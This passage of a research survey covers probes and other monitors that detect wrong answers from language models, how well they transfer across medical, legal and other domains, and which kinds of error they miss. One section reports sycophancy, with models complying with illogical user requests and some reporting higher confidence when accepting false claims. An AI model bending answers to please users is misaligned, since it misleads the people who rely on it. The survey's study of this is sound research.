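Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose there are only two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But their Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 1) / (√10 × √10), or 0.8, so they rank most answers alike.

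Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (measured by R²), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the probe trained on the target domain was nearly perfect there. Any other probe whose scores closely follow that probe's scores must also rank the answers well.

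The measure explains transfer after the fact, but a hospital can't use it to predict whether a probe from elsewhere will work, because one of the two probes in the formula must already have been trained on the target domain. A hospital with enough labels to train that probe could use them to test the imported one instead.

### Training on many datasets and leaving out the target

A fairer test of broad training keeps the target domain out of the training data. In an early example, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single hyperplane, the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between right and wrong answers, could work for every task.

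One study used 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, training probes on 41 datasets and testing them on the other eight. Those eight came from three tasks missing from the training data: answering short questions, summarising, and completing sentences. On Llama-2-7B, the probes were right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell from 82% on its own questions to 54% on the same eight datasets.

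The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose with the number of tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. A builder could therefore get most of the benefit from about 400 labelled answers, provided they came from many sources.

Local labels still helped. When Liu, Chen and colleagues added training examples from the eight test datasets, the accuracy of a logistic-regression probe rose from 69% to 79%. More than half of this gain came from the two summarising datasets. A language model had written the false summaries, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. A difference-of-means probe gained only about one percentage point.

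In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much larger benefits from joint training. They compared a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone with one trained on three datasets, and tested both on a dataset not used to train either. The table gives the average AUROC on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER).

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets |
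|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Joint training hardly helped three versions of GPT-2, an older model, with gains of 0.003 to 0.052. The GPT-2 models were all smaller than the other models and had not been trained to follow instructions, so either difference could explain the result.

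These gains may overstate the value of variety. TruthfulQA is an unusual dataset to train on because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions that a model may repeat with confidence. The joint probe was also trained on more ordinary questions, and a probe trained on just one ordinary dataset might have done nearly as well.

Cho and colleagues also excluded HaluEval from the averages because its questions, passages and answers are structured very differently from TruthfulQA's. The TruthfulQA probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it. An operator can't exclude unfamiliar data this way. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the signal there was strong but lay in a different direction.

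### Nine medical datasets

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of broad training within one field in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* They used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and nine sets of medical questions from sources such as government health pages, patient forums, licensing exams and online consultations. A probe read the hidden state at the end of each question and predicted whether Gemma's answer would be wrong. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

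They repeated the test on five reading-comprehension datasets, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. In every row of the table except the last, the probe had no labels from the dataset it was tested on.

| Training data and features | Medical | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| One other dataset, all 2,560 features | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other datasets, all 2,560 features | 0.627 | 0.763 |
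| All other datasets, 250 random features | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| All other datasets, 250 selected features | 0.689 | 0.807 |
| The target dataset, all 2,560 features | 0.637 | 0.759 |

Pooling eight medical datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.558 to 0.627, about the same as training on the target dataset. However, the probes trained on the target dataset were weak, with only about 420 labelled questions each for 2,560 features (the numbers in the hidden state).

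Jafar and colleagues then tried to keep only the features that predict errors everywhere. For each feature and each source dataset, they calculated an F-statistic, which is large when the feature's average differs a lot between right and wrong answers compared with its ordinary variation. The best rule for the medical questions was:

score = average F / (standard deviation of F + 0.00001)

The average and standard deviation are taken across the source datasets, so the rule ranks features higher when they are equally informative in all of them. Keeping the top 250 features raised the AUROC to 0.689. This looks like good evidence that these features carry a common medical error signal.

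When Jafar and colleagues picked 250 features at random, ten times over, the average AUROC was 0.678. About four-fifths of the improvement from 0.627 to 0.689 therefore came from using fewer features, regardless of which ones. A probe with 2,560 weights and a few thousand training questions can easily fit incidental patterns in those questions, such as their topics or style, and one with 250 weights is less able to. The remaining improvement of 0.012 could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.040).

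The selected features weren't consistent either. The F-statistic measures the size of a difference but ignores its direction, so a feature could be high before wrong answers in one dataset and low before them in another. Only 10.7% of the selected medical features differed in the same direction in all eight sources. A revised rule that accounted for direction raised this to 58%, but its AUROC was 0.677, the same as for random features. On reading comprehension, the original rule did slightly worse than random selection, and a simpler rule gave the 0.807 in the table.

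Another control had a similar result. V-REx penalizes a probe for fitting some source datasets better than others, which is meant to make the probe rely on signals the datasets share. It reached 0.669 on the medical questions, well above ordinary pooling. But when Jafar and colleagues ran the same training procedure without the penalty, it reached 0.690. The benefit came from the procedure, which limited each update and stopped training early, rather than the penalty.

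Pooling training datasets did not help across different kinds of task. Probes trained on all nine medical datasets averaged 0.500 on reading comprehension, and those trained on reading comprehension averaged 0.489 on medicine. The two kinds of task differed in subject, in whether a passage was provided and in how answers were graded, so any of these differences could have caused the failure.

Even the best medical figure is low for clinical use, and Jafar and colleagues say nobody should use these probes as autonomous safety filters. They tested the probes on one small model, at one layer, before the model had written anything. Several patient forums also had very few errors in the test data, so their individual scores are unreliable.

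### Unlabelled questions and a handful of labels

A hospital may have thousands of its own questions but no labelled answers. Jafar and colleagues tested whether such questions could help, using a method called CORAL. It transforms the training data so that the features vary, and vary together, as they do in the target data:

A = C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2)

C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target data, and the method multiplies each source hidden state by A. For a single feature with variance 4 in the source and 9 in the target, A is 3/2.

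CORAL raised the medical AUROC of one probe from 0.657 to 0.691 using just under 100 unlabelled questions from each target. Much of that gain came from one patient forum, where AUROC rose from 0.539 to 0.819, but the forum's test set had only eight errors. AUROC fell by 0.081 on a set of African medical questions. The gain for the best medical probe was too small to distinguish from chance, and both reading-comprehension probes did slightly worse. The method is hard to use safely because an operator without labels couldn't tell which of these results to expect.

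Adding a few labelled examples from the target also helped little. This version of the pooled medical probe had an AUROC of 0.619 with no local labels. This fell to between 0.604 and 0.615 with one to ten labels and rose to 0.641 with 50. Random feature selection scored above 0.641 without any local labels.

This was a harsh test of local labels. The training procedure gave them, however few, as much total weight as all the source examples combined, so one unusual question could count as much as thousands of others. The probe also used all 2,560 features, and Jafar and colleagues did not try adding local labels to the 250-feature version, which would be the natural choice in practice.

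A simpler probe may need fewer labels. Cho and colleagues reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions, then scored each answer by its distance from the average right answer and the average wrong one. On GPT-2, this gave an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labels and 0.76 with 100. They report that 25 labels recovered 90% of the full result, but the share is closer to 70% when measured as improvement over the 0.5 that guessing would give. Their labels came from matched right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, so they were cleaner than the labels a hospital could collect from its own logs.

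### Why the results on mixed training differ

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and it did badly on a seventh, which seems to contradict the gains from joint training. Part of the difference is that they compared their mixed probe with one trained on the target task, while Cho and colleagues compared theirs with one trained on a single unusual dataset. A mixed probe can easily beat one trained on an unusual dataset and still lose to one trained on the target task. The results of Liu, Chen and colleagues fit this pattern, since broad training raised accuracy from 54% to about 70% and local examples raised it further.

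The choice of datasets matters too. In the medical experiment, all the sources were health questions without a supporting passage. Azizian and colleagues' mixture contained factual questions, biology, reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a left-out task sometimes did not closely resemble any of the other six.

Adding a second training dataset isn't enough by itself to close the gap. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained probes for Llama-2-7B on one or two datasets and tested them on a third. Training on both datasets changed the AUROC by −0.010 to +0.019 compared with training on the better one alone. Keeping only the 300 most informative features, or adding signals such as the model's token probabilities, helped in some cases and hurt in others.

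Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, found a modest benefit from varied data. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A separate error monitor, which they call a calibrator, predicted whether each answer was correct. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the five highest probabilities BERT gave to possible answers.

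The monitor was trained on Wikipedia questions and a second dataset, then tested on a mixture of Wikipedia questions and a third dataset. The system could decline questions, but the answers it gave had to be 80% accurate.

| How the system decided when to answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48% |
| Monitor trained on Wikipedia questions | 54% |
| Monitor trained on Wikipedia questions and a second dataset | 56% |

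The model's own probability did badly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on Wikipedia questions but only 45% of the time on the others. Training the monitor on even one unfamiliar dataset helped it correct for this. The improvement was largest when that dataset resembled the one used for testing, such as when both took their passages from web searches. None of the datasets helped much with questions that required combining several facts.

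### Changing the labels instead of the data

Collecting dozens of datasets takes work, so Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to get a more general signal from a single dataset in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. If a model's wrong trivia answers tend to be longer than its right ones, an ordinary probe can learn to flag long answers, which works on trivia and fails elsewhere.

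To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate.

| The model's answer | Added word | What the probe should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | appropriate |
| Right | False | inappropriate |
| Wrong | True | inappropriate |
| Wrong | False | appropriate |

With equal numbers of all four cases, neither the length of an answer nor the added word is enough by itself to indicate the correct prediction. Long answers, for example, are followed by appropriate and inappropriate words equally often.

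The researchers trained probes on TriviaQA for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters each and tested them on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about less familiar people and things. The table compares the new labels with ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

| Model and test set | Ordinary labels | True/False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |
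| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 |

The new labels did better in five of the six tests. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary labels did better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if probes trained on the ordinary labels had learned shortcuts that work only on trivia.

However, the scheme doesn't remove the shortcuts completely. A probe could still use length just as effectively by learning that "True" is appropriate after a short answer and "False" after a long one. A linear rule on length and the added word can't represent this combination, but the small neural networks that Bhandari and colleagues used can. Also, one kind of probe read the added word, while the other read the end of the answer. The added word may have prompted the model to assess the answer, much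 as a direct question would. The cause of the improvement remains uncertain until somebody compares both labels at the same position.

All three datasets consist of short factual questions, so the study is evidence of better transfer between similar datasets, but it does not test transfer from trivia to medicine or law.

### Checking reasoning beyond mathematics

Some monitors, called process reward models, score each step of a model's reasoning. Researchers have trained them mostly on mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such monitors work in other subjects.

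Llama-3.1-8B wrote several solutions to each multiple-choice question. The monitor gave every step a score from 0 to 1, and each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. The system added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer and selected the answer with the highest total. If two solutions with scores of 0.2 and 0.3 reach B, and one with a score of 0.9 reaches C, the system selects C, although a plain vote would select B.

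With 16 solutions per question, the best mathematics-trained monitor raised accuracy on mathematics by 4.8 points over a plain vote. It added 0.35 points in law, 0.34 in philosophy and 0.31 in biology.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a monitor, VersaPRM, on questions from 14 subjects. It improved law results by 7.9% over a plain vote, compared with 1.3% for a mathematics-trained monitor. To check whether the gain came only from familiarity with the test's format, they trained one version on mathematics questions from the same collection and another on an equally large mixture of subjects. The version trained on the mixture did better overall, and slightly better even on mathematics.

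But the training data contained law questions from the same collection as the test, so VersaPRM had local labels for every subject. Its results, like those of the joint probe of Ying and colleagues, show that one monitor can cover many domains when it has examples from each. How well VersaPRM would do on a subject outside the 14 in its training data remains untested.

Those labels were cheap because a larger Llama model produced them, reading each solution alongside the correct answer and marking the first bad step. The researchers estimated that it labelled about 75% of the solutions correctly. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, the model agreed with only 7% of the solutions it had previously marked as sound, down from 83% agreement with human judgement. A law firm could copy this method for exam questions with known answers, but it would have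 no answer key for a new client's case.

Local examples can also be more useful than a much larger number of examples from elsewhere. *Grounding Probes* (2026) compared probes trained on 15,090 human-labelled answers with their source documents against probes trained on up to 428,619 question-and-answer examples labelled automatically by word overlap. The smaller set gave AUROCs 0.16 to 0.24 higher. The probes also differed in other ways, and a closer comparison narrowed the gap to between 0.08 and 0.21. Better labels, in addition to the matching format, may explain some of the remaining advantage.

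### Routing between monitors

An operator can use both kinds of monitor. A router, a small classifier that identifies the subject or task, can send each answer to a local monitor where one exists and to a generic monitor otherwise. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest such a system for applications that cover several kinds of knowledge, such as a legal assistant that also handles financial questions. *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents* (2025) supports using local monitors, since it found that error patterns were fairly stable within a domain but differed between domains.

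Recognising the task is often easier than recognising a wrong answer. When Azizian and colleagues plotted the hidden states of answers from seven tasks, most tasks formed separate clusters, but the difference between right and wrong answers was much less visible. A router could use those clusters to choose a monitor with almost no extra computation. However, some questions belong to two fields, and errors can be missed if the router chooses the wrong monitor.

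Routing can't replace missing labels. Azizian and colleagues' detector with 16 small networks was a learned router, and it didn't help on a task missing from its training data. An operator with labels from every field could instead train one shared monitor, as Azizian and colleagues also did.

A local monitor also isn't always better than the generic one. On iCliniq, a set of online medical consultations, the probe that Jafar and colleagues trained on local questions had an AUROC of 0.479, compared with 0.833 for the probe trained on the other eight datasets. Gemma was wrong on only about 6% of the iCliniq test questions. At that rate, the roughly 420 local training questions would contain about 26 errors, too few for a probe with 2,560 features to learn much about errors. The test set had only eight errors, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the case illustrates why an operator should count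 labelled errors as well as labelled answers. The generic monitor is the safer default until a local one outperforms it on held-out local answers.

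## Which errors each kind of monitor misses

A monitor can have a good overall AUROC and still miss almost every error of one kind. The overall AUROC is the average of the monitor's AUROCs on the different kinds of error, weighted by each kind's share of all errors. If a monitor has an AUROC of 0.92 on 80% of a model's errors and does no better than guessing (0.5) on the other 20%, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

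The monitor is useless against the second kind of error, called a coverage gap, even though that result looks respectable. It flags these errors no more often than it flags right answers, so changing the threshold won't help. External checks have coverage gaps too. Looking up a citation can confirm that a case exists, but not that it supports the lawyer's point, and a test suite passes faulty code if no test triggers the fault.

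Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, give an extreme example. They tested three statistics of a model's internal activity on artificial answers to simple questions. Two of the statistics detected answers that broke off early, each with an AUROC of 0.83, but scored only 0.03 and 0.08 on answers that contradicted themselves. The third scored 1.00 on contradictions and 0.39 on broken-off answers.

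### Errors that a model repeats

Tan and colleagues studied errors that a model repeats every time it answers the same question. They took the model's most likely answer, then sampled 15 more with some randomness. They called the first answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing.

In one example, a model always named aluminium instead of magnesium as the lightest widely used structural metal, a mistake that also appears on many websites. In another, it said a new moon occurs when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, but that is when the Moon is full.

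The detectors were tested on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia (TriviaQA) and science (SciQ) questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
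| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy misses wrong answers that the model repeats, almost by definition, because it gives repeated answers the lowest possible risk score. Correct answers sometimes vary, so they can get higher risk scores than repeated wrong ones.

The drop for probes is more informative, because a probe doesn't compare repeated answers. The probes in the middle column had an advantage, since all the wrong answers in their training data were self-consistent errors. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse.

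Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, tried to avoid the circularity. They grouped errors by whether at least two of three sampled answers agreed, then measured how much the full responses varied in wording and meaning. AUROC was still 0.08 to 0.29 lower for the repeated errors than for the others. For two models that write by gradually refining a whole text, a detector that used the record of a single answer's refinement scored 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors, so that record can help detect them to some extent.

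The share of errors that are repeated depends heavily on the definition of a repeated error. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, it is 77% in the Darshan study and about 19% in the Tan study, where all 16 answers had to agree.

Larger models make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them are self-consistent. These are the counts on TriviaQA from Tan and colleagues:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
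|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

A generic monitor may get worse as the model improves if self-consistent errors become a larger share of the model's errors. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.45 on self-consistent errors and 0.91 on the rest, regardless of model size. If the self-consistent share rose from 7% to 29%, its overall AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.78.

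### Adding a second model's hidden states

Different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-7B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B made the same one only 5% of the time on trivia questions and 16% of the time on science questions. The highest overlap, 29%, was between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on science questions.

Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

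score = (1 − λ) s₁ + λ s₂

Here s₁ is the score from the original model's probe, s₂ is the score from the second model's probe, and λ is the second probe's weight. λ was tuned on labelled answers, but 0.5 also worked well. The second model only reads the answer, so this method takes much less compute than sampling many new answers.

For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on trivia, the AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.95 with Llama-3.1-70B as the second model, and to 0.94 with Qwen2.5-72B. With 3-billion-parameter models from the same two families, it reached only 0.88 and 0.87. The second model's size therefore mattered more than its family, and much of the benefit may come from the extra facts stored in a larger model. An operator who already uses the strongest available model can't get that benefit.

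### Facts that changed after training

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2 who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. The answer was Tom Wolf, who was governor at the model's training cutoff in September 2022, but Josh Shapiro had since replaced him.

In a test using 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs and company owners, signals of uncertainty, consistency and correctness were poor at identifying facts that had changed since a model's cutoff. Their average AUROCs across six models were 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained specifically to detect changed facts scored 0.80 to 0.93.

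In a simulation where the operator could look up only 20% of the questions, choosing them with the specialised probe found 63% of the outdated answers. Choosing them by the model's uncertainty about its first token found 45%, and using an ordinary correctness probe found 29%. Random checks would have found about 20%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the uncertainty signal and the correctness probe, which are meant to detect wrong answers rather than changed facts.

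A formula that uses no information from the model found 49%:

risk = 1 − exp(−ρ(t − τ))

Here ρ is how many times a year the answer changed before the cutoff, t is the date in the question and τ is the cutoff date. If the holder of a job changes once every four years, ρ is 0.25, so three years after the cutoff the risk is 1 − exp(−0.75), or 0.53. An operator could use this formula for any fact whose past changes have known dates.

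An external check should catch outdated answers if its source is current, but it will confirm them if the source is as old as the model's training data. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example in which a model states a real but outdated legal standard as current law. Looking up the old decision would only show that it exists and says what the model claims.

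### Omissions

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. Word-by-word probes can't flag omissions. Giving a monitor the source document helps less than one might expect because, as *AbsenceBench* (2025) explains, a language model can attend only to text that is present.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether general-purpose models detect omissions as reliably as other errors. They made copies of accurate medical consultation notes, each with one fact removed, added or changed, and had the models score the notes against the consultation transcripts. When a fact had been added or changed, the eight judge designs scored the altered note below the original 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact had been removed, they did so 50%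 to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did both steps in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The single-prompt version also had more room to reason than the original judges, which may explain some of its gain. Both versions missed omissions when the note still mentioned the fact under another heading.

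Training on medical records can help a monitor identify which missing facts matter. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in the summary. Their system, OmitEHR, takes the 100 sentences it ranks as most important and flags those that the AI's summary doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, clinicians checked ten sentences per summary flagged by OmitEHR and ten flagged by a system that used a general model to rank importance. At least one of the two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten from OmitEHR, compared with 3.3 from the other system. But OmitEHR learned from summaries that clinicians wrote, so it may miss facts that they routinely left out.

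### Answers bent to please the user

Suppose a user claims that Tylenol is unsafe and asks for a notice telling patients to take acetaminophen instead. The request is illogical because the two are the same drug. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave five leading models requests like this one. The models complied up to 100% of the time, even though they had the knowledge to recognise the problem.

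Sampling the answer again is unlikely to help if the same false claim is in every prompt. Stated confidence isn't dependable either. In *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in theorem proving, two Qwen3 models reported higher confidence when they accepted the user's false claim, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 usually reported lower confidence. A confidence threshold that works for one model could therefore be useless for another.

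Probes trained on ordinary falsehoods did badly on answers like these in the tests by Ying and colleagues. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) compares a model's internal signs of belief with its explanation. This method had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.73 on three small models, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for a simpler baseline.

An external check should do better when its source contradicts the user's false claim. For example, if a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, checking the decision would show that she joined the majority. An operator without such a source could remove the claim from the prompt, ask the model again and see whether the answer changes.

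### The wrong patient or the wrong state

A statement can be true in general and wrong for the person who asked. A standard blood-pressure target, for example, may be unsafe for a frail patient who often falls. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes 178 failures by a model that reviewed patients' medicines in Britain's public health service. Only 25 were factual errors, while in 49 the model had failed to adapt a protocol to the patient.

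Models make the same kind of mistake with laws and policies. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) asked models about US state policies and found that they repeatedly gave another state's figure. GPT-5.6 Sol did this on 25 of 153 questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 10. Because the models repeated these answers, semantic entropy would probably miss many of them.

An external check that accepts any document supporting the figure would also miss a figure from the wrong state, because it would find a document from that state. The check needs the user's state and has to confirm that the source applies there before checking the figure. When a tenant asks how long a landlord has to repair the heating and doesn't give a location, any single deadline in the answer is suspect.

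The check also needs the state's full records. When *Right Number, Wrong State?* left out each state's own past values and alternative ways of reporting them, the apparent number of wrong-state answers was three to five times as high.

### Errors in the reference source

A monitor that checks answers against an external source can approve a harmful answer if the source is wrong. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes an incident in which hospital staff attached another patient's electronic record to a woman's file, and she received drugs that weren't on her usual list. A monitor that compared a summary with the drugs in that file would not have flagged an error.

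A self-signal is independent of the file in principle, but it will probably show little uncertainty if the model has faithfully copied an incorrect drug list from the file. Comparing two records that staff keep separately, such as a hospital chart and a pharmacy's dispensing history, is more likely to expose the mistake.

Smaller errors in reference documents are common. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets against the consultation transcripts and found material discrepancies in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. One doctor only thought the patient had "a little contusion" but recorded it as a definite diagnosis. A monitor that treated these notes as the truth would flag some correct answers and approve some wrong ones.

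### Questions that don't fit the monitor

Domain-specific monitors also have trouble with questions outside their field. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested MiniCheck, a program that compares claims with evidence. Its better version had an AUROC of 0.99 when it was given full profiles of the scientists in the questions, but only 0.51, close to chance, on school mathematics problems, where it had no such profiles. A "not covered" verdict like CHECK's reduces this problem.

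Questions that mix domains are harder to recognise. Suppose a patient asks whether to sue a hospital for missing a fracture. A legal monitor can check the filing deadline and the cited cases, and a medical monitor can check whether an earlier X-ray would have changed the treatment. But the patient's claim also depends on whether the delay caused an injury that the law compensates. The model could get both the medicine and the law right but combine them wrongly, and sending each sentence to the appropriate monitor would leave the combination unchecked.

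A router can also choose the wrong monitor. Suppose a medical monitor catches 80% of errors, but the router sends 5% of medical questions to a legal monitor that catches only 10% of them. Overall recall drops only from 80% to 76.5%, so the operator may not notice. The additional missed errors are all in answers to the misrouted questions, which are probably the unusual ones. Running a generic monitor on every answer can catch some of these errors.

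### Coverage gaps by kind of monitor

In this table, the generic monitor uses self-signals and the domain-specific monitor uses an external check. A probe trained on medical or legal errors is specialized for a domain, but it uses self-signals, so it shares many of the gaps in the middle column. "Measured" means a study tested this kind of monitor on this kind of error, and "reasoned" means we inferred the entry from how the monitor works.

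| Kind of error | Generic monitor | Domain-specific monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | Semantic entropy fails and probes weaken (measured) | Catches it if the source covers the claim (reasoned) |
| Fact changed after training | Ordinary signals find some; a specialised probe finds more (measured) | Catches it if the source is current (reasoned) |
| Omission | Has no missing words to score (reasoned) | Open-ended judging nearly fails; listing facts first helps (measured) |
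| Bent to please the user | Weak, and varies by model (measured) | Catches it if the source contradicts the claim (reasoned) |
| Wrong patient or state | Resampling probably misses repeated errors (reasoned) | Catches it if the check uses the right patient or state (reasoned) |
| Error in the source | Misses it if the model trusts the source (reasoned) | Approves answers that repeat the error (reasoned) |
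| Outside the monitor's scope | Still gives a usable score in some new fields (measured) | Can fall to guessing without suitable evidence (measured) |
| Mixed question | Scores the whole answer, with its usual gaps (reasoned) | May miss the step that joins the fields (reasoned) |
| Sent to the wrong monitor | Unaffected if it runs on every answer (reasoned) | Loses the benefit of the right source (reasoned) |

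Most of the favourable entries for domain-specific monitors are based on reasoning rather than measurement. Researchers have measured how self-signals fail on particular kinds of error more often than how external checks perform on the same errors.

### How much a second monitor adds

The two kinds of monitor miss different errors, which is a good reason to use both, but the benefit depends on how many errors both catch. If one catches 60 of 100 errors and the other catches 70, together they catch 60 + 70 minus the number caught by both.

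| How the catches overlap | Caught by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 60 | 70 |
| Misses are independent | 42 | 88 |
| As little as possible | 30 | 100 |

If the misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, of the errors, so together they catch 88%. False alarms can also add up. If each monitor flags 10% of right answers, together they flag between 10% and 20%, or 19% if their false alarms are independent. An operator could require both monitors to agree before flagging an answer, but with independent misses that would catch only 42% of the errors.

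Real monitors often miss more of the same errors than they would if their misses were independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96. Two reviews by Claude found 64, but two by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the benefit may come from using a better reviewer, not a different one. The study was small and relied on an automatic program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

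The code-review results of Yang and colleagues show a similar pattern. If the human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 had missed errors independently of each other, their combined recall would have been 86% rather than the actual 82.1%.

Repeating the same unreliable check can also help. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, one run of the verifier caught 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. This is close to what we would expect if each run missed errors independently. However, the audit covered only answers that some version of the verifier had flagged, so the 59 exclude any errors that no version flagged. The true recall is therefore probably lower, and the runs' misses probably overlap more.

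Overlap also varies with the kind of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared the mistakes of two detectors on five kinds of hallucination. The number of mistakes they shared, divided by the number that either one made, ranged from 0.13 to 0.50 and was highest on a kind that both often misjudged. A second detector of this sort may therefore add little on the hallucinations for which the operator most needs it.

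Better models may not solve this. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which more accurate models had more similar errors. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Tan and colleagues found a much lower overlap of 5% to 29%, but they also counted questions that the second model got right, so the two results don't conflict.

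None of these studies measured how many errors a self-signal and an external check both miss. The overlap should be smaller, because a falsehood the model has learned doesn't change what is in a database. An operator would need to test both on the same labelled errors to confirm this.

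## Whether thresholds and guarantees carry over to a new domain

A monitor can rank answers equally well in two domains and still need a different threshold in each. A linear probe, for example, uses the function σ to turn a weighted total into a risk. Suppose that on trivia a right answer has a total of −1 and a wrong one a total of 1. Their risks are 0.27 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If the style of clinical notes adds 2 to every total, the risks become 0.73 and 0.95. The wrong answer still has the higher risk, but the monitor now flags both.

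*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measured this effect across 20 domains, using a probe that detects whether a model is complying with a request, not whether its answer is right. The probe ranked cases almost as well across domains (average AUROC 0.943) as within a domain (0.952). The researchers also set a threshold in each domain that flagged 5% of the negative cases, then used it in the other domains. The false-alarm rate rose only to 7% for the median pair of domains, but it was at least 26% for the worst 5% of pairs.

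### How the error rate changes precision

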